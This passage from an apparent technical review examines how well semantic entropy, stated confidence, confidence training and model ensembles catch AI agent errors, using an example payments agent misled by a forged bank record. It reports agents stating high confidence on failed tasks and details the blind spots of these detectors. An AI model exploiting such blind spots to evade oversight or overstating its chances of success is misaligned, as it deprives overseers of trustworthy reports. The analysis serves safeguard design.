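The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeated exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of testing for entailment. Two long summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same group. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, a measure that keeps the degrees of similarity instead of forming groups reached an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.492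 for standard semantic entropy. The samples therefore varied in informative ways that the grouping had hidden. For payments, where changing one digit can change who gets the money, the grouping step should compare account numbers exactly.

The company paying the invoices would also want to know how often unanimous answers are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two models answering general-knowledge questions in Chinese and English. When all the samples had the same meaning, between 14% and 44% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the question set. These rates are for quiz questions and don't carry over to invoices, but they show that an answer isn't nearly certain to be right just because all the samples agree.

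An agent's own earlier mistakes can also make its samples agree. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, write long factual answers and checked their claims against the web. Within runs of consecutive false claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims (10,900 in total) than on the first ones (2,858). His explanation is that a model treats what it has already written as given, so its next words become predictable again even though they rest on an error. The test compares false claims only with one another, so it doesn't show how many a detector would miss. But an agent's log works in a similar way, because once it contains the line "the supplier has changed banks", each new sample starts from that premise.

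### Looking beneath the samples

Sampling discards information in the model's probabilities. If a model assigns a 95% probability to the account it names, ten samples will usually all name the same account, but the token probabilities in each sample still show the 95%. Pawar and colleagues use these probabilities in a score called TopK, which adds the average entropy over the leading candidates for each token (a word or piece of a word) to the variance of each answer's average log-probability across the ten answers.

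Among queries whose answers all fell into one group, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But the scores overlapped heavily, with between 21% and 56% of hallucinated answers scoring below the median correct answer, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. Token probabilities therefore recover part of the signal, and how much depends on the dataset. They recover nothing if the model copies a false account number with a probability close to 1.

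Ma and colleagues go one step further back, to the logits. These are the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores. Logits of 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and −5, about 0.99995 for the first token in both cases. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost level matters, because earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble the training data. Their measure, semantic energy, groups the samples as before and then averages the negative logits of the tokens over the answers in a group:

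$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in c} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_\theta\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $z_\theta$ is the logit of each token. When all the samples had the same meaning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it gives every such case the same score, while semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67.

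This is an improvement, but the lower end is close to chance. Ma and colleagues also point out that the training objective doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so any link between high logits and adequate training is a by-product of how engineers initialise and regularise the network. They tested the measure on questions that the models answered from memory, but a forged record written in ordinary business language may well produce high logits because the text is familiar.

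### When the samples are actions

Applying semantic entropy to an agent requires deciding when two actions mean the same thing. The usual method tests for entailment, which is a relation between statements, and a tool call isn't a statement. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tried the usual entailment model on calls generated by one language model and got an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they only checked whether the text of two calls was identical.

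Requiring identical text is too strict, because calls that list the same arguments in a different order do the same thing. Ye and colleagues therefore also convert each call into a syntax tree, which represents the function and its arguments, and group calls whose trees match. This raised the average AUROC on their combined tasks from 0.72 to 0.74. But a syntax tree doesn't show that looking up a supplier by name and by number returns the same record. If five of ten proposed calls look up a supplier by number, three look up the same supplier by name, and two look up a different supplier, grouping by syntax tree gives an entropy of 1.03 nats, while grouping by effect would give 0.50.

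What matters for an agent is what an action does. Let $W'$ be the condition of the outside systems after an action, and let $O$ be the tool output. Two actions $a$ and $a'$ are then equivalent in state $E$ if they lead to the same results with the same probabilities:

$$a \sim_E a' \iff P(O, W' \mid a, E) = P(O, W' \mid a', E)$$

Whether two calls are equivalent depends on the state of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. "Pay the account on file" and "pay the account ending in 4471" are equivalent as long as the account on file ends in 4471. If a thief replaces the account on file with their own, the first call pays the thief, while the second still pays the supplier. A grouping step that uses only the text of the calls can't detect this change. If all ten samples are "pay the account on file", semantic entropy is zero both before and after the edit, even though the call now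 pays the thief.

Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. Before paying, the agent might sensibly read the correspondence, look up the supplier or check the purchase order. If its ten samples split 4, 3 and 3 among these steps, the entropy is 1.09 nats, slightly more than for the ten payments to three different accounts. A threshold that stops those payments would also stop these harmless checks. Some questions also have several valid answers. In AmbigQA, the accepted answers to a question about how many members a criminal jury has include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

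Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem when they applied semantic entropy to biographies. On repeated attempts, a model might write about a person's family first or their profession first, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves. They solved this by extracting each claim, generating questions that the claim would answer, and sampling answers to those questions. For an agent, a designer could similarly sample answers to "Which account should receive this payment?" instead of sampling the agent's next step. This would remove the harmless variation, but the designer would need to know which question is decisive, and entropy would still be low if the agent gave the same wrong answer ten times.

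### How it performs on function calls

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of semantic entropy with simpler scores for tool use. They took their tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model receives a request with descriptions of the available functions and must write the correct call. In 400 "simple" requests, the model has one function and must fill in its arguments. In 200 "multiple" requests, it must first choose among several functions. Another 200 "parallel" requests require several calls to the same function, and 200 "parallel-multiple" requests require both choosing among functions and making several calls. In a further 240 requests, the only available function can't do what the user wants, so any call is an error. The researchers kept only those requests where a model made a call anyway, between 37 and 215 depending on the model.

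They tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and sampled ten calls for each request. The main alternative to semantic entropy needs only one call, generated by always choosing the most likely token. Its score is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in that call. If every token has a probability close to 1 except for one at 0.8, the sum is about 0.22. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight models.

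| Requests | Semantic entropy, identical text | Semantic entropy, matching syntax trees | Likelihood of a single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Multiple | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Parallel | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| All four combined | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| All four and unanswerable | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The differences are small. Across the eight models, the single-call score beat the better version of semantic entropy by a statistically significant margin only when the tasks included unanswerable requests. On answerable requests alone, semantic entropy caught up if the researchers sampled 30 calls instead of ten, or raised the temperature (which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens) from 1 to 1.5. Neither change closed the gap once they added the unanswerable requests, which are the benchmark's closest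 equivalent to the unfamiliar situations where an agent would most need semantic entropy to work.

Semantic entropy can be low when the agent is wrong because a function's description fixes most of what the model has to write in a call, so sampled calls vary little. The average token in a call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions, and ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average instead of 6.4. In one example, a model looking up the value of a sculpture added the argument "year=1882", which the function doesn't accept. All the sampled calls contained this mistake, so the semantic entropy was zero. The token "year" had a somewhat lower probability than its neighbours, and the single-call score reflects that.

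Even the better score misses many errors. On the parallel-multiple requests, accuracy rose from 79% to 86% when the system refused the 30% of calls rated most uncertain by a version of the score restricted to the tokens that carry meaning. About one in seven of the remaining calls was still wrong. The models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Ye and colleagues note that providers of the strongest models tend not to disclose the probabilities needed to compute such scores. More importantly for agents, the benchmark ends with the call, before any tool returns a result. The experiment therefore measures how well these scores detect errors in translating an honest request into a call. It doesn't test what happens when the agent reads something false, or how to combine scores over a whole task.

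### Which unfamiliar states raise semantic entropy

Semantic entropy depends only on the model, the sampling settings and the text in the prompt, so if the world changes and these don't, the entropy stays the same, apart from sampling noise. For example, a supplier's bank may have closed the account listed in the database, a notice the agent hasn't opened may have lowered an approval limit, or an update may have made a tool redirect payments. If the agent's sampled proposals all agreed before such a change, they will still agree after it, even if the action they propose is now wrong.

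When the text does change, semantic entropy may or may not rise. It rises if the new text leaves the decisive point unclear and the model resolves it differently across samples. This might happen when a record lacks an account number or an email contradicts the supplier database. Entropy stays at zero if the text supplies a definite answer that the model accepts, or if the model always fills the gap the same way. For example, an agent that always reads the discount field as a percentage will compute the same wrong discount from 0.02 in all ten samples. A forged email that contradicts the database can also lead to the same error in every sample if it explains why the database is out of date.

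Semantic entropy may or may not reveal that a model is unfamiliar with an invoice that a supplier has sold to a lender. If the model always proposes paying the supplier, the entropy is zero. If it proposes the supplier six times and the lender four times, the entropy is 0.67 nats, which would flag the unfamiliar record. But in the familiar case where two open invoices match the same payment reminder, the entropy is 0.69 nats if the agent picks each invoice five times. Ma and colleagues argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, while Ciosek and colleagues treat it as a measure of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The lender example supports the second view, since missing knowledge can split the samples just as ambiguity does. The agent therefore can't tell from the score alone whether to look for more information about the lender or ask which invoice the supplier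 meant.

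## How well do agents state their own chances of success?

Instead of comparing sampled answers, a designer can simply ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Verbalized confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities, and it can refer to a whole task instead of a single answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write the quantity they ask for as

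$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

where $t$ is the task, $M$ is the underlying model, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information the model has when it answers.

### Before, during and after a task

Agents have the least information when they are asked for their chances of success before they have done anything. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) show a model only the text of a task, ask for its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1, and average five replies. Kaddour and colleagues let the model read the relevant files first, but not change or run them.

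During a task, the agent can report its confidence as a number with every tool call. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares this with two alternatives, in which the model either writes the number between its reasoning and the call or answers a separate question after each step. After the task, the agent or a second copy of it can review the work and estimate the probability that the finished work is correct.

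The timing of the question limits what an agent's estimate of its own success can depend on. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers using a database in which an account number has been altered. If the company asks for an estimate before the agent opens the database, the alteration can't affect the answer. If the company asks afterwards, the agent has read the altered record, but it judges the payment by the same false record that led to it.

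### Where the number comes from

A model generates its stated confidence one token at a time, like the rest of its output, and the number need not match the probability it gave to its action. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could produce the number, by reading it off the token probabilities or by separately evaluating how well the answer fits the question.

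A model's stated confidence can also be nearly constant. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images, under 19 conditions that included low light and image compression. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and was 0.87 in a low-light condition where its accuracy was only 22%. A confidence measure taken from inside the model separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. The model therefore had usable information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

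*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. In nearly every test, stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

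If the same holds for agents, a pessimistic rule based on stated confidence is partly circular, because a 95% rating for a payment would in part mean that the agent is ready to make the payment.

Researchers disagree about how much better a model's internal state predicts its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe of a model's activations, its internal numerical state, can predict how often the model gets a question right. The direction for this information in the activations is nearly at right angles to the one for stated confidence, so a change along one barely affects the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a weaker signal, where probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62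 from token probabilities.

### One hundred software tasks

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct test of agents' predictions in February 2026. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects. The required changes average 107 lines across about four files, and an agent's changes count as correct if they pass the projects' tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate run of each model estimated the chance of success. The table gives 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

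| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
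| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models were far too confident. Across all methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a cutoff at 70% would have missed most failures. The evidence on whether the predictions distinguish successes from failures is weaker, because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. Only one interval in the table lies wholly above chance, and its lower end is 0.51, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the predictions are useless or modestly useful for this purpose.

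The models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing a patch than after, although they had less information. The difference was in the same direction for all three models but was not statistically significant for any of them. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. One model, asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, first gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A tidy forged record could reassure a paying agent in the same way, though nobody was trying to deceive the models here.

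In a comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both overrated their own patches and each other's, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

Estimates made during the task looked more cautious, but they mostly did not distinguish tasks the agent would solve from tasks it would fail. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Its confidence dropped in 97% of tasks, and GPT's in 71%. But the average for tasks that later succeeded stayed within five points of the average for those that later failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, since its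 AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the task, but this rests on 22 successes.

If a company had called in a person whenever Claude's estimate at the three-quarter mark was below 50%, it would have interrupted many good attempts along with the bad ones. Those estimates averaged 17%, so they must have been below 50% on at least two thirds of all tasks.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also prompted the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. On one task, the agent's one-line patch failed. An ordinary review had given it an 85% chance of success because the patch matched the pattern of the surrounding code. The review that looked for bugs found that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

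Across all tasks, this prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents. ECE may have fallen because the models lowered their estimates for bad patches in particular, or because they lowered every estimate, which automatically reduces ECE when most patches fail.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on incorrect ones, so the search lowered its confidence without much helping it tell the two apart. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on incorrect ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These larger gaps suggest that the search gave Gemini and Claude some real information, but neither gap is statistically significant.

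Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's overconfidence more easily with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success. This lowered ECE to 0.01, but rescaling can't improve the ranking, so AUROC stayed at 0.58. When a score ranks cases this poorly, recalibration mostly moves every estimate close to the average success rate.

This matters for pessimism, as the earlier example shows. The agent should pay only if the probability that the account is genuine is above 93.6%. Suppose it states 97% for every payment, but only 90% of the accounts are genuine. Before recalibration, it makes every payment, including those to thieves. After recalibration, it states 90% each time, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't pay even genuine suppliers.

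Kaddour and colleagues found a similar conflict between calibration and ranking when they combined GPT's predictions from before and after each task. Taking the lower prediction gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.32 compared with 0.44 for the higher one. But the higher prediction better separated the tasks that succeeded from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.57.

### Newer models on terminal tasks

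Suvarna and colleagues published similar measurements in October 2026 for tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model with publicly available weights, with two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 solved 73% of tasks and predicted about 86%. Tmax-9B solved 55% and predicted about 77%, and Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% and predicted about 80%. Predicted success rates varied much less across the models than actual success rates.

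All three agents lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, so stated confidence responds to difficulty. But their confidence fell by less than their success rates, and their overconfidence rose from 13, 22 and 38 percentage points to 15, 24 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

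Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the Brier score gives some indication of how well the estimates separated successes from failures. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark. A model that always predicted GLM-5.2's true success rate of 72.8% would score slightly better, at $0.728 \times 0.272 \approx 0.198$. GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 points too high on average, and subtracting 13 points from each would lower its score by $0.13^2 \approx 0.017$, to about 0.19. This is only slightly better than the constant prediction, so the estimates contained little information beyond the average success rate.

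Ratings of finished work were more useful here. For each task, the models rated 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the attempt with the highest rating. On the easier benchmark, choosing at random would have given a correct attempt 42% of the time, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have done so 85% of the time. GLM-5.2's choices were correct 64.6% of the time and Tmax-9B's 55.4%. The logs that the models rated contained commands and their outputs, including error messages and test results. This may explain why GLM-5.2 could tell good attempts from bad ones, but some failures, such as a payment to an altered account, produce no error message.

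The best systems now solve 87.4% of the harder benchmark's tasks, compared with 62% for GLM-5.2. At that rate, average overconfidence can't exceed 12.6 points, even if a model always predicts a 100% chance of success. Lower overconfidence in stronger models therefore doesn't by itself show that they can predict which tasks they will fail.

### Search tools and code tools

The kind of tool an agent uses also appears to affect its stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools explained in a prompt, and with tools after reinforcement learning. The tools were a search engine for factual questions and code execution for mathematics problems. The researchers measured average confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three setups, so lower is better.

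Agents' confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. For search, it rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.901 with the prompt and 0.948 after reinforcement learning on one set of factual questions, and from 0.859 to 0.911 and 0.967 on another. For code, it fell from 0.968 to 0.915 and then 0.868 on competition problems from 2024, with the same pattern on two other sets of problems.

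Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools' feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something, and the act of searching seems to raise the model's confidence in its answer. The explanation is plausible, but the two tools were tested on questions about different subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the questions. The lowest of all these figures is still an average confidence of 86% in wrong answers.

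Xuan and colleagues class search as an evidence tool, and code execution and SQL, the standard language for database queries, as verification tools. If an agent queries a database for a supplier's account number and mistypes a column name, it gets an error message. But if a thief has edited the record, the query runs without error and returns the thief's account number. To pay the supplier correctly, the agent needs a tool that can reveal the particular error that would make the payment wrong.

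### Training an agent to predict its own success

The experiments above took the models' stated numbers as they came. A natural reply is that developers can train agents to state better ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, does this by rewarding the confidence $c$ that an agent states at each step according to whether the whole attempt eventually succeeds ($Y=1$) or fails ($Y=0$):

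$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success given the log so far is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, so the agent's average reward is highest when it states $c = p$. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 90% earns 0.43. In live training, the agent makes six attempts at each task, and an update reinforces steps whose success and confidence reward are above the average for that task. Hathidara adds a reward for correct formatting and a small term that keeps the numbers from collapsing to 0 or 1.

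He trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, using four versions of this reward. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the agent didn't become worse at the chores. Much of the drop in ECE came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, as average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and an overall success rate of about 20%.

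Hathidara then asked which comparisons had improved. An agent can get a good AUROC by recognizing which tasks are hard, or by recognizing that one attempt at a task is going worse than another. For comparisons between attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. On the tasks where he could compare trained and untrained agents directly, all four trained versions scored slightly lower than the untrained agent, but none of the differences were significant. None of the four met the criterion he had set in advance for this comparison.

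The measured gain was in ranking tasks, and it was already present at the first step, before the environment returned any feedback. That helps a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but it doesn't help with an altered supplier record, because the agent reads the record only after starting the task and the request to pay looks the same whether or not the record was altered.

Results from other environments are mixed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the trained agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but there was no gain over all the steps. Hathidara retrained the agent in TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a second environment but doesn't show that confidence learned in one environment carries over to another.

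In live tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded too rarely, with or without training, for a useful comparison. Training on recorded WebShop sessions had raised AUROC from 0.462 to 0.850. But a formula using only the step number and output length reached 0.799 on the same recordings, so much of that score may reflect how far along the session was.

### What training can damage

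Rewarding an agent for its stated confidence can also make it worse at its task. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. At a confidence of 0, correct and wrong answers both earn 0. An agent with a 20% chance of being right averages only 0.04 if it tries and reports that chance honestly, so it has little incentive to try. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's discrimination on factual questions (AUROC) rose from 0.600 to 0.941 and its calibration also looked far better, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

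Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights. If both weights are 1, the agent with a 20% chance earns 0.24 on average for an honest attempt. Accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%, and AUROC reached a more modest 0.699.

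Training that doesn't reward confidence can still damage other uncertainty estimates. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting that it can't help. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is 1 if the model gives every token it writes a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. Before training, wrong decisions tended to have higher perplexity than right ones. Reinforcement learning for correct decisions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.5%, but the model became more certain of its wrong decisions as well as its right ones, and the overlap between the two perplexity distributions grew from 34.5% to 70.2%.

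Zhou and colleagues fixed this by rewarding a correct choice more when it has lower perplexity than the wrong one. The overlap went back to 35.3%, and accuracy rose to 80.8%. They measured this only on the benchmark that supplied their training questions, so it isn't clear whether the separation would hold with other tools.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence a better predictor of success while making its token entropy a worse one. Before Hathidara's training on recorded sessions, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. Afterwards, stated confidence was the better predictor in all three, and token entropy had an AUROC of 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop. Both scores are below chance, so the model was more certain of its words on steps from failing sessions than from successful ones. A designer who adds confidence training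 therefore has to recheck any safeguard that relies on token probabilities.

### Environments absent from training

The best evidence that trained confidence carries over comes from Xuan and colleagues. They trained three small models to answer questions with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on SimpleQA-verified, whose questions come from a different source. With the same search engine, the reward that separates right from wrong answers lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all three models. The researchers then replaced the search engine with live web search, which returns noisier results. The table compares ordinary search training with training that also rewards confidence.

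| Live web search | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, confidence training | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.659 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.831 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.825 | 0.765 |

Calibration carried over for all three models, but discrimination was better for one and worse for two. Xuan and colleagues describe this as robust transfer, which fits the calibration results better than the AUROC figures. The web also made the questions easier. Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary training answered 34.8% correctly with the old copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% with live search, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213 without any training in confidence. An overconfident agent looks better calibrated whenever its success rate rises. A harder test would use an unfamiliar tool that makes the agent fail more often.

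There is also a reason in the reward itself to expect trouble. The confidence that earns most is the success rate among training cases with the same log:

$$c^*(h) = P_{\text{train}}(Y = 1 \mid h)$$

In the earlier example, thieves raise the share of altered invoices from 1% to 20% without changing how the invoices look. An agent trained on the old invoices would still state 99% confidence, which is above the 93.6% threshold for paying, so it would keep paying.

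The formula gives no value for a log unlike any in training, such as the first one that names a lender as payee. The agent will still state a number, but training never rewarded or penalized its estimates for such logs. It might state 50% because the log looks odd, or 99% because most payments in training went well, and both habits would have earned the same reward.

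## Does disagreement among models reveal unfamiliar situations?

Sampling one model repeatedly can't expose a mistake it makes every time. Asking it to rate its own work doesn't help either if the rating depends on the same mistake. An ensemble runs several models on the same task and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. If one model always reads a supplier's discount of 0.02 as 0.02%, a second model that reads it as 2% will propose a different payment.

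### Why separately trained networks diverge

Training determines a network's predictions where there are plenty of data. Elsewhere, they depend partly on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. For example, if a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is 0 in every training case, training can correct $w_1$ but never changes $w_2$. Two copies that learn $w_1 = 3$ but start with $w_2$ at 0.5 and −0.5 agree whenever $x_2$ is 0, as in training. Their predictions differ by 1 when $x_2$ is 1 and by 10 when $x_2$ is 10.

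Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the general result for linear models with more weights than training cases. The variance of the members' predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that the training inputs don't cover, and $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The factor $\lVert Px\rVert^2$ is what a designer wants, because it is zero for familiar kinds of input and grows as inputs depart from them. But $\alpha$ is an engineer's choice. Doubling it quadruples the variance although the data haven't changed, so the amount of disagreement can't serve directly as an error bound $\Gamma$.

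### Total uncertainty and disagreement

The earlier formula for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty also applies to an ensemble, with the members standing in for the plausible versions of a model. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it becomes

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

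The last term is the members' disagreement, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far each member's prediction is from the average.

Suppose one model in an ensemble gives a 90% probability that an account is genuine and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is 0.325 nats, and the remaining 0.368 nats come from disagreement. If both models give a 99% probability that a thief's account is genuine, the total uncertainty is only 0.056 nats and the disagreement is zero.

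Ensemble members can also agree because they have all learned to hedge. Young's experiment used ensembles of eight small networks, trained on problems with a hidden rule. Under one version of the rule, the answer was "yes" 90% of the time, and under the other, 10%. The two versions were equally likely, and the networks' examples did not show which one applied. Knowing the version would remove 0.368 nats of uncertainty, so disagreement should equal 0.368 nats if it correctly measures the missing knowledge. The networks' disagreement was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 at the end, because they had all learned that 50% was the best guess. An agent could still detect the uncertainty from their total entropy, but an error bound based on disagreement alone would be close to zero.

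### From image classifiers to language models

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles of neural networks partly so that uncertainty would be high on inputs far from the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on distorted photographs, posts from unfamiliar newsgroups, and advertising records in which they had replaced category codes with random ones. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. However, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs differed more from the training data.

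Later work found that disagreement shrinks as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network behaves like many small ones averaged together, so two large networks disagree less. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but were equally accurate. Their disagreement still separated digits from pictures of clothing, slightly better than that of narrower networks. Disagreement can therefore shrink and still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but a threshold set on small models may be too high for large ones. Disagreement can also shrink with more data, and Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows.

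Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the same trend in language models. Disagreement about the next token fell with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold larger model therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement. They also relate disagreement to error. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average prediction loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their pooled prediction, and $E$ the loss that no model could avoid:

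$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E)$$

The first bracket is the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, and the second is the part that remains after averaging the members' predictions. If two members assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the correct token, their average loss is 1.20 nats and their averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69, so disagreement accounts for the difference of 0.51. If both assign it 10%, the loss is 2.30 nats before and after averaging, so disagreement accounts for none of it.

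Two of their results favour ensembles. The error that remains after pooling shrinks faster with size than disagreement does, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the total, although how large a share depends on the estimate of $E$. Disagreement was also higher on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. A cautious agent needs disagreement to rise on unfamiliar input in this way, but the task here was next-token prediction, and the unfamiliar text was not written to deceive.

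### Substitutes for a full ensemble

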